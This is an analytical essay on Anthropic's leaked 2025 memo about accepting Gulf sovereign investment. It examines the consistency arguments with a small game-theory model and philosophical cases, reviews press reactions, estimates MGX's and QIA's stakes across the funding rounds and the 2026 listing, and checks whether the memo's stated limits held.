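| Promise | Anthropic will hold firm if investors ask for more | Requests that it refused or granted |
| Implied promise | Anthropic will build no data centres in the region | Its data centre contracts |
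| Implied promise | It will enforce its usage policy there | Action against customers who break the rules |
| Value judgement | Enriching dictators is a real downside, but the plan is right overall | No evidence alone can settle it |
| Value judgement | Selling Claude in the region is good if both conditions hold | Evidence of benefit and harm can inform it |

Outsiders can check some of these promises far more easily than others. A large data centre is hard to hide, and a publicly listed company has to disclose a good deal about its major shareholders and their rights. The promise to hold firm against investors' requests is much harder to verify, because investors would make those requests in private. Anthropic's executives might also avoid a decision because they thought an investor would dislike it, even if no investor had asked them to.

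## Does the failure of a common rule justify taking the money?

Amodei answered the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that a company does not contradict itself if it urges a rule of "No one is allowed to do x" and then does x once the rule has failed. Politicians often reason this way. In 2010 President Obama attacked a Supreme Court ruling that let outside groups spend without limit on American elections. Two years later his campaign asked donors to support one of these groups, because he did not want to run without one when his opponents had them. Russ Feingold, a former senator from his own party, still criticised him.

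Feingold could accept that Obama was consistent and still think he had chosen badly. Anthropic could also be consistent and still have chosen badly, so it helps to separate the part of Amodei's argument about consistency from the part that would show he was right.

### The argument in steps

In the steps below, x stands for some dealing with authoritarian governments that helps the company that does it and harms others.

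1. The world would be better off if no AI company did x.
2. Anthropic therefore urged a rule to stop every company from doing x.
3. The rule failed, and rivals are now doing x.
4. If Anthropic alone refuses, it falls behind and prevents little of the harm.
5. Wanting a rule for everyone does not commit a company to keeping that rule alone.
6. So Anthropic can do x without contradicting what it urged.
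7. By doing x, Anthropic adds less harm than the good it does by keeping up.
8. Doing x does not much reduce the chance of getting the rule back.
9. So Anthropic is right to do x.

Amodei's remark about consistency supports his argument through the sixth step. To go further, he had to show that Anthropic would do little harm and would not make the rule less likely to return. He discussed the harm elsewhere in the memo, when he weighed enriching dictators against staying on the frontier. The published excerpts contain nothing about how the investment might affect whether the rule returns.

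The fifth step is true of only some rules. A campaigner against slavery who lost the vote on a ban could not justify buying slaves by saying he had only wanted a ban for everyone. He wanted the ban because owning people wrongs them, and that reason applies to him whatever his neighbours do. Obama, by contrast, objected to what unlimited spending by everyone did to elections, and one candidate abstaining would hardly have changed that.

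Only some of Anthropic's reasons for opposing Gulf data centres depended on what other companies did. The Gulf states' hold on the AI supply chain grows with every company that builds there, so one company staying away makes a limited difference. But a government that stole the weights of a single frontier model would have them even if no other developer had built there. The risk of theft gives a company reason to stay out whether or not a common rule exists, and Amodei did still rule out building there.

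### A game with three companies

A small game with invented numbers makes the trade-off easier to see. Three AI companies each decide whether to take Gulf money. Taking counts as 1 and abstaining as 0, and each company's payoff is:

payoff = 3 × (own choice − average choice of the other two) − h × (number of takers)

The first part of the formula covers competition. A company gains if it has money that its rivals lack, and loses if only its rivals have the money. The second part covers harm, where h is the harm that each company that takes the money does to every company, including itself. For instance, all AI companies might suffer if authoritarian governments gained more influence over the industry.

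With h set at 1, the payoffs are:

| Rivals who take | Payoff from abstaining | Payoff from taking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| One | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | −5 | −3 |

Taking the money is better by 2 in every row, because the company gains 3 in competition and loses 1 through the harm it causes. All three companies therefore take it and end up with −3 each, when each would have had 0 if all had abstained. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company in this position can sincerely want a binding rule, which would make it better off by 3, and still take the money without one.

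The result depends on h. Taking the money changes a company's own payoff by 3 − h, so abstaining is better whenever h is above 3, whatever the others do. If h is 4 and both rivals take it, a company gets −11 by abstaining and −12 by joining them, so it would be foolish to join in just because they had.

Amodei's decisions fit this pattern if he thought the harm from building data centres was above the threshold and the harm from selling shares was below it. He was willing to let rivals have the advantage of building in the Gulf, so he evidently did not believe that a failed rule excuses everything it would have banned.

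The top row of the table is a problem for Amodei's argument, though, because a selfish company takes the money even when both rivals abstain. Such a company would also support a binding rule, so supporting the rule and then taking the money is not evidence of a conscience. Amodei implied that Anthropic was better than this and would have stayed away if the others had. Its record is consistent with that, since it raised no money directly from Gulf sovereign funds until after OpenAI had. But a company that hadn't needed the money yet would have the same record.

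The formula also leaves out rivals' losses and the interests of people who live under these governments. When one company takes the money at h = 1, it gains 2 but each of its two rivals loses 2.5, so the three together lose 3. A company that gave everyone's interests equal weight would abstain, unless it thought its own success was worth more to the world than a rival's.

Amodei does seem to believe that about Anthropic. Yet in a Big Technology Podcast interview of 30 July 2025 (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he said that in a race to the bottom "it doesn't matter who wins", because everyone loses. He was talking about companies rushing out unsafe systems, and Gulf money did not come up. If the same were true of a race for Gulf money, Anthropic would do the world little good by keeping up.

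He answered this in the same interview. Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top", in which it adopts a good practice and others copy it, and he said being a powerful commercial competitor helps. On this view, the money buys influence over how the industry behaves. That could be true, but it is also convenient, and the leaders of OpenAI or xAI could tell themselves the same about their own companies.

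The size of the competitive gain is uncertain too. Amodei told the podcast that Anthropic could basically compete with $20 billion against rivals with $100 billion, because its researchers got more out of each dollar. Ten days earlier he had told his staff that staying on the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf capital. Both statements can be true, but a chief executive has reasons to sound confident in public and to emphasize need when justifying an unpopular decision. If the gain from taking the money were 1 rather than 3, any harm above 1 would make abstaining the better choice.

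### Could the rule have come back?

The Diffusion Rule was gone by July 2025. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026) contrasts Biden's detailed export controls with Trump's more transactional approach. The Trump administration had just announced a huge campus in Abu Dhabi and was not going to ban American companies from using it. Companies never had to comply with the rule, so nobody knew how well it would have worked.

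Chip policy as a whole was less settled. Transformer reported in the week of the leak that Senator Tom Cotton was citing the White House's AI Action Plan to support his Chip Security Act, which would require checks on chips' locations. Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee wanted to soften the bill by making the checks periodic instead of continuous. Neither version would have kept American data centres out of the Gulf. But Congress was still making rules on chips, Anthropic was still lobbying on them, and a later president could revive the old rule.

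If the game includes future policy, a fairly small effect on that policy can outweigh a large gain this year. Suppose a restored rule would last five years. Every company would get 0 instead of −3 in each of those years, so the rule would be worth 15 to each. Taking the money now is worth 2, so Anthropic does better by taking it only if this lowers the chance of restoring the rule by less than 2/15, or about 13 percentage points. If the rule would last ten years, the limit falls to about 7 points.

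Anthropic's example might influence other companies. Amodei said on a podcast that after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, people inside other companies who wanted a similar policy could point to Anthropic's, which "gave those people permission" to argue for one. Seeking Gulf money could have the opposite effect, because an employee elsewhere who objected to such funding could no longer cite Anthropic as a frontier developer that didn't seek it. This probably mattered little by mid-2025, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted MGX as an investor.

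The effect on Anthropic's own lobbying is a bigger concern. Anthropic had been the main developer arguing for strict controls, and Amodei admitted that Gulf investors would gain some soft power over it. If the company became even slightly quieter about data centres in the Gulf, the campaign for a rule would lose one of its few supporters in the industry. But a company that falls behind the leading developers also loses some influence in Washington. No one has measured either effect, and a careful version of Amodei's argument would have had to compare them.

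### Data centres and shares

Amodei's argument also has a gap. Anthropic had urged a rule about where companies put data centres, but it was now selling shares.

The failure of a rule against building data centres in the Gulf might excuse Anthropic for building there, but Anthropic did not intend to do so. It had never asked for a rule against selling shares to Gulf states, so no such rule had failed. In April 2025 it had even counted foreign investment in American data centres among the merits of the Diffusion Rule. A rule against "getting deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East" would cover both activities, but Anthropic had not publicly urged one that broad.

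So the failure of a common rule is a weaker justification for taking the money than Amodei wanted. He also needed that justification less than he thought, because Anthropic never called for a ban on Gulf shareholders and so does not contradict itself by seeking some.

The rule's failure matters more as an explanation of why Anthropic was at a disadvantage. Rivals could now use the Gulf's money and its energy. Anthropic refused to build there, and proposed to make up some of the difference by taking only the money and spending it on computing power elsewhere. Someone who wanted to ban a practice can reasonably do something milder to keep up with people who engage in it.

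Selling shares to Gulf states clearly carries less risk of theft than building data centres there. It probably also exposes the company to less pressure, because an investor can only withhold future money, while a host government can cut off a working data centre. But it may enrich rulers at least as much, since shares in a fast-growing AI company could easily earn a fund more than renting out computing power would.

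Amodei had tried to separate money from control before. He told the podcast that he had given Sam Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board because he had heard that Bankman-Fried was hard to work with. Bankman-Fried turned out to be far worse, and Anthropic, which never had him as a director, survived the collapse of FTX. But FTX went bankrupt soon after it invested, so the episode is weak evidence about the soft power of a fund that can keep investing for decades.

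I find the defence that the investment was a milder substitute more convincing than the one about consistency. It explains why Anthropic ruled out data centres but not investment, and it still treats enriching dictators as a downside, as Amodei did.

The failure of a common rule does not explain why Anthropic became more willing to take money from Gulf governments than it had been in 2024. When the company excluded the Saudi fund from the FTX sale, GZERO Media took this as a sign that some American AI companies would be slow to accept the regulatory risks of Gulf money. No common rule had required Anthropic to turn the Saudis away, so the failure of a common rule would be an odd reason to stop doing so. However, the memo concerned the UAE and Qatar, and Anthropic may have continued to exclude Saudi money.

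### Reactions in the summer of 2025

Most press reactions focused on Anthropic's change of course and paid little attention to the reasoning about rules. Tangermann, writing for the technology site Futurism, attributed the change to greed, saying Amodei was "seeing the dollar signs" and could not let his conscience win. Suspicion is reasonable when someone discovers a justification just as he needs the money, though he may have persuaded himself without meaning to deceive anyone. But we can't tell from the motive whether the justification is any good. Tangermann also wrote that AI companies which had built their names on ethics were increasingly abandoning it as they raced for funding. Amodei could agree with that entirely, because if competition wears down every company's standards, the remedy is a rule that binds them all.

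Evans (2025), a technology analyst with a weekly newsletter, called the decision part of "a race for capital" and wrote that Anthropic had previously ruled out such investors on human rights grounds. That would make the reversal harder to defend, because a company that refuses an investor for imprisoning his critics has no reason to change its mind when a rival accepts his money. But in 2024 CNBC's sources gave national security as the reason and named only Saudi Arabia. A security objection can weaken if the company finds terms that reduce the risk.

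The Decoder quoted Amodei's earlier statement that democracies must set the terms for powerful AI, partly "to prevent human rights abuses within authoritarian countries". His best reply is that shareholders with no say in the company don't set the terms. That addresses who controls AI, but not the human rights abuses. The benefits he foresaw for people in the Gulf would come from selling Claude there, which Anthropic could do without taking their rulers' money.

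Kurko's gentler view, that the dilemma might be unavoidable, excuses Anthropic more than the memo did. Anthropic could have avoided the dilemma by accepting a greater risk of falling behind. Its defenders have a stronger argument if they say that the choice was avoidable but worth making.

Transformer, whose readers follow AI policy closely, mentioned the memo in one sentence, without comment, in an issue mostly about the Action Plan. This suggests that some specialists thought the government's decisions were bigger news than the memo.

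The closest known thing to a public defence was an indirect remark by Amodei. He told the podcast that if one company was willing to slow down, "that doesn't stop all the other companies", or America's adversaries. That is true, but it shows only that one company's restraint isn't enough. It can still do some good, as Amodei believed about the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Amodei also gave an example on the podcast of Anthropic holding to a principle on its own. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was offering AI researchers enormous pay to join him. Amodei told staff that Anthropic would not match individual offers, because it was unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He said far fewer people left Anthropic than left other companies, and that the episode unified the staff, who stayed because they believed in the mission.

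A researcher may accept less pay to work for a company she admires, but a chip supplier won't lower its prices for that reason. If Amodei was right about why people stayed, Anthropic's reputation for principle helps it compete. Gulf money could damage that reputation, and a full account of the competitive gain would have to subtract that loss.

### Hypocrisy and inconsistency

Critics used "hypocrisy" for two complaints that need different answers. A company is inconsistent if its actions conflict with its stated principles. A hypocritical company usually also pretends to be better than it is or blames others for what it does itself. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocrites do wrong by exempting themselves from the criticism they aim at others, as though their own interests deserved more protection.

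By Wallace's standard, Anthropic would have been a hypocrite if it had condemned OpenAI for taking MGX's money and then asked for some. It is not known to have condemned OpenAI for this. Its public warnings were about data centres, and in the memo Amodei criticised competitors for being willing to train their largest models in the region. He held Anthropic to the same standard. The charge of hypocrisy would be much stronger if the company later built a training cluster in Abu Dhabi or attacked a rival for having Gulf shareholders.

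The complaint about pretence is harder to dismiss. Anthropic had told the White House that authoritarian regimes were courting American AI companies, and it was known for taking that danger seriously. Amodei explained his plan to the staff, but outsiders learned of it from a leak. Companies normally keep talks with investors private, and he was frank with his employees. Still, Anthropic's spokesperson answered questions about the memo without mentioning investors, and so passed up a chance to correct an image that no longer quite matched the company's plans. The Intercept was still pressing the point in June 2026, when it contrasted the company's wish to keep AI from repressive regimes with Abu Dhabi's part-ownership.

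### "If we don't, others will"

A defender of the memo could add that refusing Gulf money would not have kept that money out of AI. By June 2026 MGX owned stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor. If Anthropic had turned MGX away, the fund could have bought larger stakes in the other two. Abu Dhabi's rulers would have become about as rich, and the money would have gone to Anthropic's rivals.

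This is a better argument than saying everyone else is doing it, because it identifies what would otherwise have happened to the money. It works best against the objection about enriching dictators, since they might have earned almost as much from other AI shares as they did from Anthropic's.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover showed in 1975 why claims of this sort need care. He imagined a hundred bandits descending on a hundred villagers, each of whom has a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from each bowl, no villager can notice the difference any single bandit makes, yet all the villagers go hungry. AI companies could likewise each point out that their own shares barely change what a Gulf state can afford, yet together they might give it a large stake in the most important companies of the century.

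The argument also fails for soft power, because it matters which company an investor influences. By investing in Anthropic, MGX gained some influence over a company that had campaigned against data centre projects with the Emiratis, whereas OpenAI, which it could have influenced instead, was already working on them. No rival could have caused that harm by taking the money instead of Anthropic.

### George the chemist

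Some critics would object even if every calculation came out in Anthropic's favour. Bernard Williams gave the classic example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry but cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support him and their small children, which puts the family under strain. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George replies that he opposes such weapons. The colleague isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research more enthusiastically.

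If only outcomes count, George should obviously accept, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objected that George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments around which he has built his life, and shouldn't be weighed as just one more feeling. He considered it an attack on George's integrity to demand that he drop this commitment whenever other people's plans make dropping it useful.

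Williams accepted that other considerations can outweigh integrity. In a companion case, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives and offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim will kill one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but he objected to the ideas that such decisions are easy and that it makes no difference who acts.

Like George, Anthropic has said it fears something that less worried people will pursue anyway. But George would be making weapons himself, whereas Anthropic would be selling shares to governments it distrusted. Running a data centre in the Gulf would be closer to George's job, and Amodei refused to do that even though others had agreed to. On the other hand, George would slow the weapons research by taking the job, while Anthropic would not slow any Gulf project by taking the money. Any good it did would depend entirely on how it used its place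 at the frontier.

A company's integrity is also less definite than a person's. Anthropic has no conscience to violate, but many of its employees joined because of what it stood for. Some of them might have accepted lower odds of success to avoid asking autocrats for money. The published excerpts do not show whether anyone offered them that choice.

In the podcast interview, Amodei agreed that when he left OpenAI, he knew the company would keep building powerful models without him. His host observed that he might have made them safer by staying. Amodei explained that if the people in charge are not sincere, then however much someone contributes technically, "You're just contributing to something bad". George could have said the same to his colleague. Amodei had a better alternative than George did, since he could start his own company, but he clearly did not think that "others will do it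 anyway" was reason enough to stay.

Amodei's regret in the memo may matter here. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, as quoted in The American Bazaar. In a later essay on politics, Williams argued that only people who are reluctant to do disagreeable things when they are necessary are likely to refrain when they are not. A chief executive who minds taking an autocrat's money is more likely to turn down the next request than one who doesn't. But regret is easy to express, and Anthropic's investors could test his only by asking for more.

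## The Qatari and Emirati investments, 2025 to 2026

About six weeks after Amodei sent the memo, Anthropic announced its first known sale of new shares to a Gulf state's fund, the Qatar Investment Authority. Abu Dhabi's MGX invested alongside the Qatari fund in the next two rounds and bought more shares when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq.

| Date | Sale | Amount raised | Valuation | Gulf participants |
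|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| 12 February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX (co-lead), QIA |
| 28 May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, QIA |
| 19 November 2026 | Nasdaq listing | $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion in a private sale | About $1.5 trillion | MGX |

The valuations include the money raised in each sale. There is no known public figure for what either fund paid in any of them.

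### What each fund bought

QIA's investment in Series F was probably modest. Anthropic listed the fund as one of 19 "significant investors", below ICONIQ, Fidelity and Lightspeed, which led the round. If all 22 had invested the same amount, each would have put in about $590 million. Lead investors usually put in more, so QIA may well have invested less than that. Bloomberg described most of the other money as coming from a familiar network of venture capitalists.

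MGX had a bigger role in Series G. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the American firm Coatue led the round, and Anthropic (2026) named MGX as one of five co-leads. It again listed QIA further down, among 30 significant investors. Both Gulf funds invested again in Series H in May, according to Darasha for QIA and EnterpriseAM's *MGX is in on Anthropic* for MGX. Neither led the round, for which Anthropic (2026) named four American firms as leads.

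The listing was larger than all three rounds together. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that the company had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78, then raised the number to 980 million and the price to $83. The banks managing the sale also used an option to buy another 147 million. According to Anthropic (2026), the company received $91.6 billion of the proceeds, and selling shareholders received the rest. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale.

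No Gulf fund took part in that private sale. Varghese, citing Bloomberg, reports that MGX bought its shares in the public offering. QIA may have bought some there, but companies don't normally publish a list of everyone who receives shares.

It is unclear when MGX first invested. Varghese writes that it already held a stake when it co-led Series G, but Anthropic's Series F announcement does not mention MGX. MGX may have joined Series F with an investment too small to be listed, or bought shares from an existing owner. Or Varghese may have been counting the shares that ATIC, a company owned by MGX's founding partner Mubadala, bought from FTX in 2024.

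### How much of Anthropic MGX owns

An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that when Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, the firm's stake was worth about $20 billion more than MGX had paid for it.

That figure sets a minimum for the stake. If MGX had paid nothing for its shares, it would have gained $97.17 on each and would need about 206 million of them to gain $20 billion. Because it did pay something, it gained less per share and must own more than 206 million.

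The percentage of Anthropic that 206 million shares represents depends on the total share count, and the reported valuations don't all use the same one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) takes its counts from the amended prospectus. About 13.09 billion shares would exist after the offering, and employees held options and other rights to 2.85 billion more. The offering then grew by 302 million shares, which the table adds.

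| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 | MGX's minimum stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that exist | 13.39 billion | $1.11 trillion | 1.5% |
| Those, plus shares promised to employees | 16.24 billion | $1.35 trillion | 1.3% |
| The number a $1.5 trillion valuation requires | 18.07 billion | $1.5 trillion | 1.1% |

The $1.5 trillion figure seems to have been calculated in the same way as the Series H valuation. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the Series H price as $589.01. At that price, a $965 billion valuation corresponds to about 1.64 billion shares. Anthropic must have split its shares about ten for one before the listing, because $83 would otherwise have been a steep drop in price. Ten times 1.64 billion, plus the 1.42 billion shares that Anthropic sold in November, comes to 17.8 billion shares, worth $1.48 trillion at $83 each. That is over a billion more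 shares than the counts in the prospectus can account for. Some of the difference may be shares that Anthropic owes to holders of its convertible notes, which are loans that turn into stock.

The best minimum estimate of MGX's stake is therefore about 1.5% of existing shares, or about 1.1% if every possible future share is included.

The actual stake is larger, and the valuations allow a rough estimate of its size. A Series G share had nearly quadrupled in value by the close on 19 November, allowing for the new shares sold in between but not for those issued to staff. If MGX had bought all its shares in that round, it would have paid about $7 billion for a stake worth $27 billion, or 2% of the existing shares. At the Series F price, it would have needed about $3 billion to make the same $20 billion gain. It can't have bought most of its stake in Series H, because making that gain would have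 required investing about $31 billion, nearly half the round.

MGX may have spent more than $7 billion in all, since shares from Series H and the listing had risen much less by then. The spokesperson said investing over several rounds had given the firm an attractive average price, which suggests it bought a good part of the stake early.

The gain MGX reported probably doesn't include the FTX shares. DAMAC's owner now values the shares it bought from FTX for $50 million at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News. ATIC bought ten times as many at the same price. If it kept them all, they would be worth about $30 billion, and the gain on them alone would exceed what MGX reported for its whole stake. MGX could still hold some of them if ATIC sold the rest, or if MGX bought them from ATIC later and measures its gain from the price it paid.

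Abu Dhabi may therefore own far more of Anthropic than the $20 billion figure reflects. If ATIC kept its shares, the two state-backed companies would together hold at least 3.8% of the existing stock, over half of it from the 2024 sale. No public source confirms that ATIC kept them.

MGX's gain alone equals about 40% of the money in its first fund. When Amodei called enriching dictators a "real downside", Anthropic's latest funding round had valued the company at $61.5 billion, and he probably did not expect the downside to grow this fast. Some of MGX's profit may go to outside investors, however. Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that MGX raised money from them for the fund, and they would share in the profit on anything it holds. MGX has not said how much of its Anthropic stake belongs to that fund.

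A Chinese business report, 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), ranks MGX among Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding the founders and strategic partners such as Google. MGX could hold that rank with a 2% stake because so many investors own part of the company.

### Could Anthropic have done without the money?

Amodei had written that staying on the frontier would be "substantially harder" without Middle Eastern capital. If he was right, the Gulf funds should have supplied either a large part of the money Anthropic later raised or money that no other investor would have provided.

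The Gulf investors almost certainly did not supply a large part of the $108 billion raised in the three private rounds. If MGX put in $7 billion and QIA put in $1 billion per round, the Gulf total would be $10 billion, or about 9%. An equal split among the named investors would suggest less than $1 billion from QIA in Series F or G. The true figure could be higher if MGX bought heavily in Series H, or lower if it got many of its shares early or from other shareholders.

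American technology companies offered much more. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to add up to $20 billion, and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. That list of 15 key backers, compiled by Reuters in October 2026, includes Singapore's GIC but neither Gulf fund. Some of the technology companies' money is already in the private rounds, as Quartz (2026) reports that $15 billion of Series H consisted of earlier commitments from large cloud companies.

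Money from these companies can create dependence too. Anthropic also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Amodei could reasonably have preferred some investors who weren't Anthropic's suppliers, and that describes a Gulf fund as well as Fidelity and the other ordinary investment firms that bought shares.

The other part of the test is whether someone else would have replaced the Gulf money. The listing gives the clearest evidence:

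- The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026) reported on 12 November that investors had ordered about six times the shares then on offer.
- Pereira, in *Anthropic IPO orders hit nearly 7 times shares on offer*, cites a Bloomberg report with a slightly higher figure.
- Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, puts the final total against $81 billion of stock, which again makes about six times.

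Ehsan warns that such orders are nonbinding and inflated, since investors who expect to receive only a fraction of their order ask for more than they want. But the offering would still have sold out if investors had been willing to buy only a sixth of what they requested, so Anthropic did not need MGX as a buyer in November 2026.

Demand in the private rounds is harder to judge, because Anthropic did not disclose in its Series F and G announcements how much money it turned away. Caproasia notes reports in January 2026 that Anthropic was seeking $25 billion at a valuation of $350 billion. In February, it raised $30 billion in Series G at $380 billion, or $350 billion before the new money. If the January valuation also left out the new money, Anthropic sold a fifth more stock than planned without lowering the price. That looks like strong demand, but MGX was one of the investors, and most of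 the extra $5 billion could have come from it.

If turning away both Gulf funds had forced Anthropic to cut its Series G price by 5% to attract replacements, raising the same $30 billion would have taken 8.3% of the company instead of 7.9%. Existing shareholders would have owned slightly less of the company, but Anthropic would have had just as much to spend on chips. Refusing the funds would have affected its place on the frontier only if replacement investors had stayed away even at a lower price. This seems unlikely, since the round had 30 significant investors besides the leads.

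The company's accounts also suggest that it could have done without the Gulf money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the listing documents, finds that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Since its founding it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money, less than it raised in Series F alone. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. If the Gulf funds had contributed $10 billion, Anthropic would still have had over $120 billion without it, even if no other investor had replaced it.

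A defender could reply that Anthropic needed more money than it had in the bank. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, nearly seven times its cash. Suppliers sign contracts that large only with customers they expect to be able to pay, and having more cash makes a company a safer customer. This is a good reason to raise far more than Anthropic was about to spend, but a weaker reason to raise the Gulf money, because $10 billion is about 1% of those commitments.

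### What Amodei could have known in July 2025

Much of this evidence did not exist when Amodei wrote the memo. Some investors had thought the price of the March 2025 round was too high. Faisal (2026) reports in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* that Notable Capital put about a tenth of the American part of its fund into that round. The valuation was by far the highest at which the firm had ever invested, and the bet puzzled its backers. Anthropic was behind OpenAI, and DeepSeek had just released its R1 model, which made many people wonder whether expensive American developers could keep their lead.

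Amodei had better information than those investors. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, its current sales projected over a full year, rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion in August. He could see most of that rise by July, so he had good reason to expect American investors to put in several times what they had in March.

Amodei could not have known how far Anthropic's revenue would grow. Run-rate revenue reached $14 billion by February 2026, $47 billion in May and $81 billion by the end of October. A sensible forecast in July 2025 had to include the possibility that growth would stall, or that a market fall would leave AI companies short of capital, as he had warned that spring. A chief executive who waits for such a fall before approaching new investors will probably get worse terms and may get no money.

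The memo's claim was reasonable as a precaution but overstated the need for Gulf money. The available evidence supported the view that Gulf money would help protect Anthropic against bad luck, but not that American, European and Singaporean investors would provide too little. The round that closed six weeks later suggests they would have provided enough. Even if QIA put in $1 billion, Series F would have raised $12 billion without it, more than three times as much as the previous round.

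The precaution was harder to justify by February 2026. Nvidia and Microsoft had pledged up to $15 billion the previous November, sales had nearly tripled since August, and dozens of investors were buying into Series G. Anthropic had less reason to want Gulf capital than in July, yet it gave MGX a more prominent place than it had given QIA in Series F. Amodei's argument from necessity implied that Gulf investments should shrink as other money became easier to find. Perhaps he no longer saw the Gulf funds as a last resort and treated them like any other investors. Or perhaps the company's plans had grown as fast as its funding, so money still seemed short.

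The second explanation had some basis, as AI companies could still lose investors' support. Oreskovic describes the boom as uncertain when Anthropic listed, with turmoil in Nvidia's leadership and a growing public backlash against data centres. MGX was aiming to invest up to $100 billion a year, according to EnterpriseAM, and few other investors could promise that much in a downturn.

The listing reduced Anthropic's control over who invests in it. In a private round it can turn an investor away, and in a heavily oversubscribed public offering a company and its banks can usually decide who gets shares. Since 19 November 2026, any fund, including the Saudi fund that Anthropic kept out in 2024, has been able to buy its stock on the open market without asking the company.

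## Whether the limits set in the memo held

As of December 2026, no public evidence showed that Anthropic had broken any of the four limits Amodei stated or implied in the memo, but outsiders can check only the first two in the table with any confidence.

| Limit | State in December 2026 | Has a demand tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| No data centres in the Gulf | Kept, as far as outsiders can tell | No known request to Anthropic, though Gulf states are courting American companies |
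| Purely financial investment | Apparently kept on votes and board seats; unknown on private agreements | Unknown |
| Usage policy enforced in the region | Unknown | No known case since the memo |
| Hold firm if investors ask for more | Unknown | Unknown |

### Where Anthropic's computing capacity is

Anthropic rents most of its computing power. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that the company's listing documents show $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The main sites known to the public are in the United States:

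- Amazon runs a large cluster of its own chips for Anthropic in Indiana.
- In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres in Texas and New York with the cloud company Fluidstack.
- In August 2026 the Australian investment manager Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC agreed to develop American data centres for Anthropic alone. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that the two investors will own the venture and supply most of the equity, while Anthropic pays rent. They have not said where the sites will be or how large.
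- Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, cites CNBC's sources on a six-year, $45 billion deal with the London company Nscale. It would give Anthropic 460 megawatts of Nvidia chips at a campus in West Virginia from the end of 2027.

Kobie also mentions a deal for up to 300 megawatts from SpaceX, whose main AI data centres are around Memphis, Tennessee.

Anthropic is not known to have built, rented or negotiated for capacity in the Gulf. The Nscale deal is worth only about 5% of the $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing. However, the public list of Anthropic's suppliers has gaps. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the amended prospectus with filings by Anthropic's partners and found that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, which the prospectus does not name. A smaller contract in the Gulf could be missing in the same way, though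 a campus built for Anthropic would be hard to hide.

Amazon's cloud business has data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and it is unclear whether it has ever run Claude there. If it has, the model's weights have been in the region even though Anthropic built nothing there. Amodei's condition, read literally, would allow this, but his reason for the condition also applies to rented machines, which a host government can seize as easily as ones Anthropic owns.

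The deal with GIC is close to what Anthropic recommended in April 2025, when it argued that foreign states should get computing power by investing in American infrastructure. GIC is now a shareholder in Anthropic and one of its future landlords. A Gulf fund could also become both without any chips leaving America. Varghese notes that MGX has invested in data centres as well as AI developers, but there is no public sign that Anthropic rents from a company MGX owns. If it did, the relationship would no longer be purely financial in the memo's sense, because MGX could use the lease as leverage.

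### What the Gulf offers, and what the war changed

American companies have more reason to look abroad than they did when Amodei wrote the memo. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the difficulty of building data centres in the United States. In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, and a second poll found that local opposition had risen from 49% to 61% in four months. The International Energy Agency estimates that grid limits could delay about a fifth of planned projects. Saudi Arabia and the UAE hope to host some of the computing that American companies struggle to place at home.

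The UAE's offer centres on the Abu Dhabi campus. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, the Emiratis agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank are partners in the campus, but Reuters does not name Anthropic as one. The first phase, called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion and provide one gigawatt, of which 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

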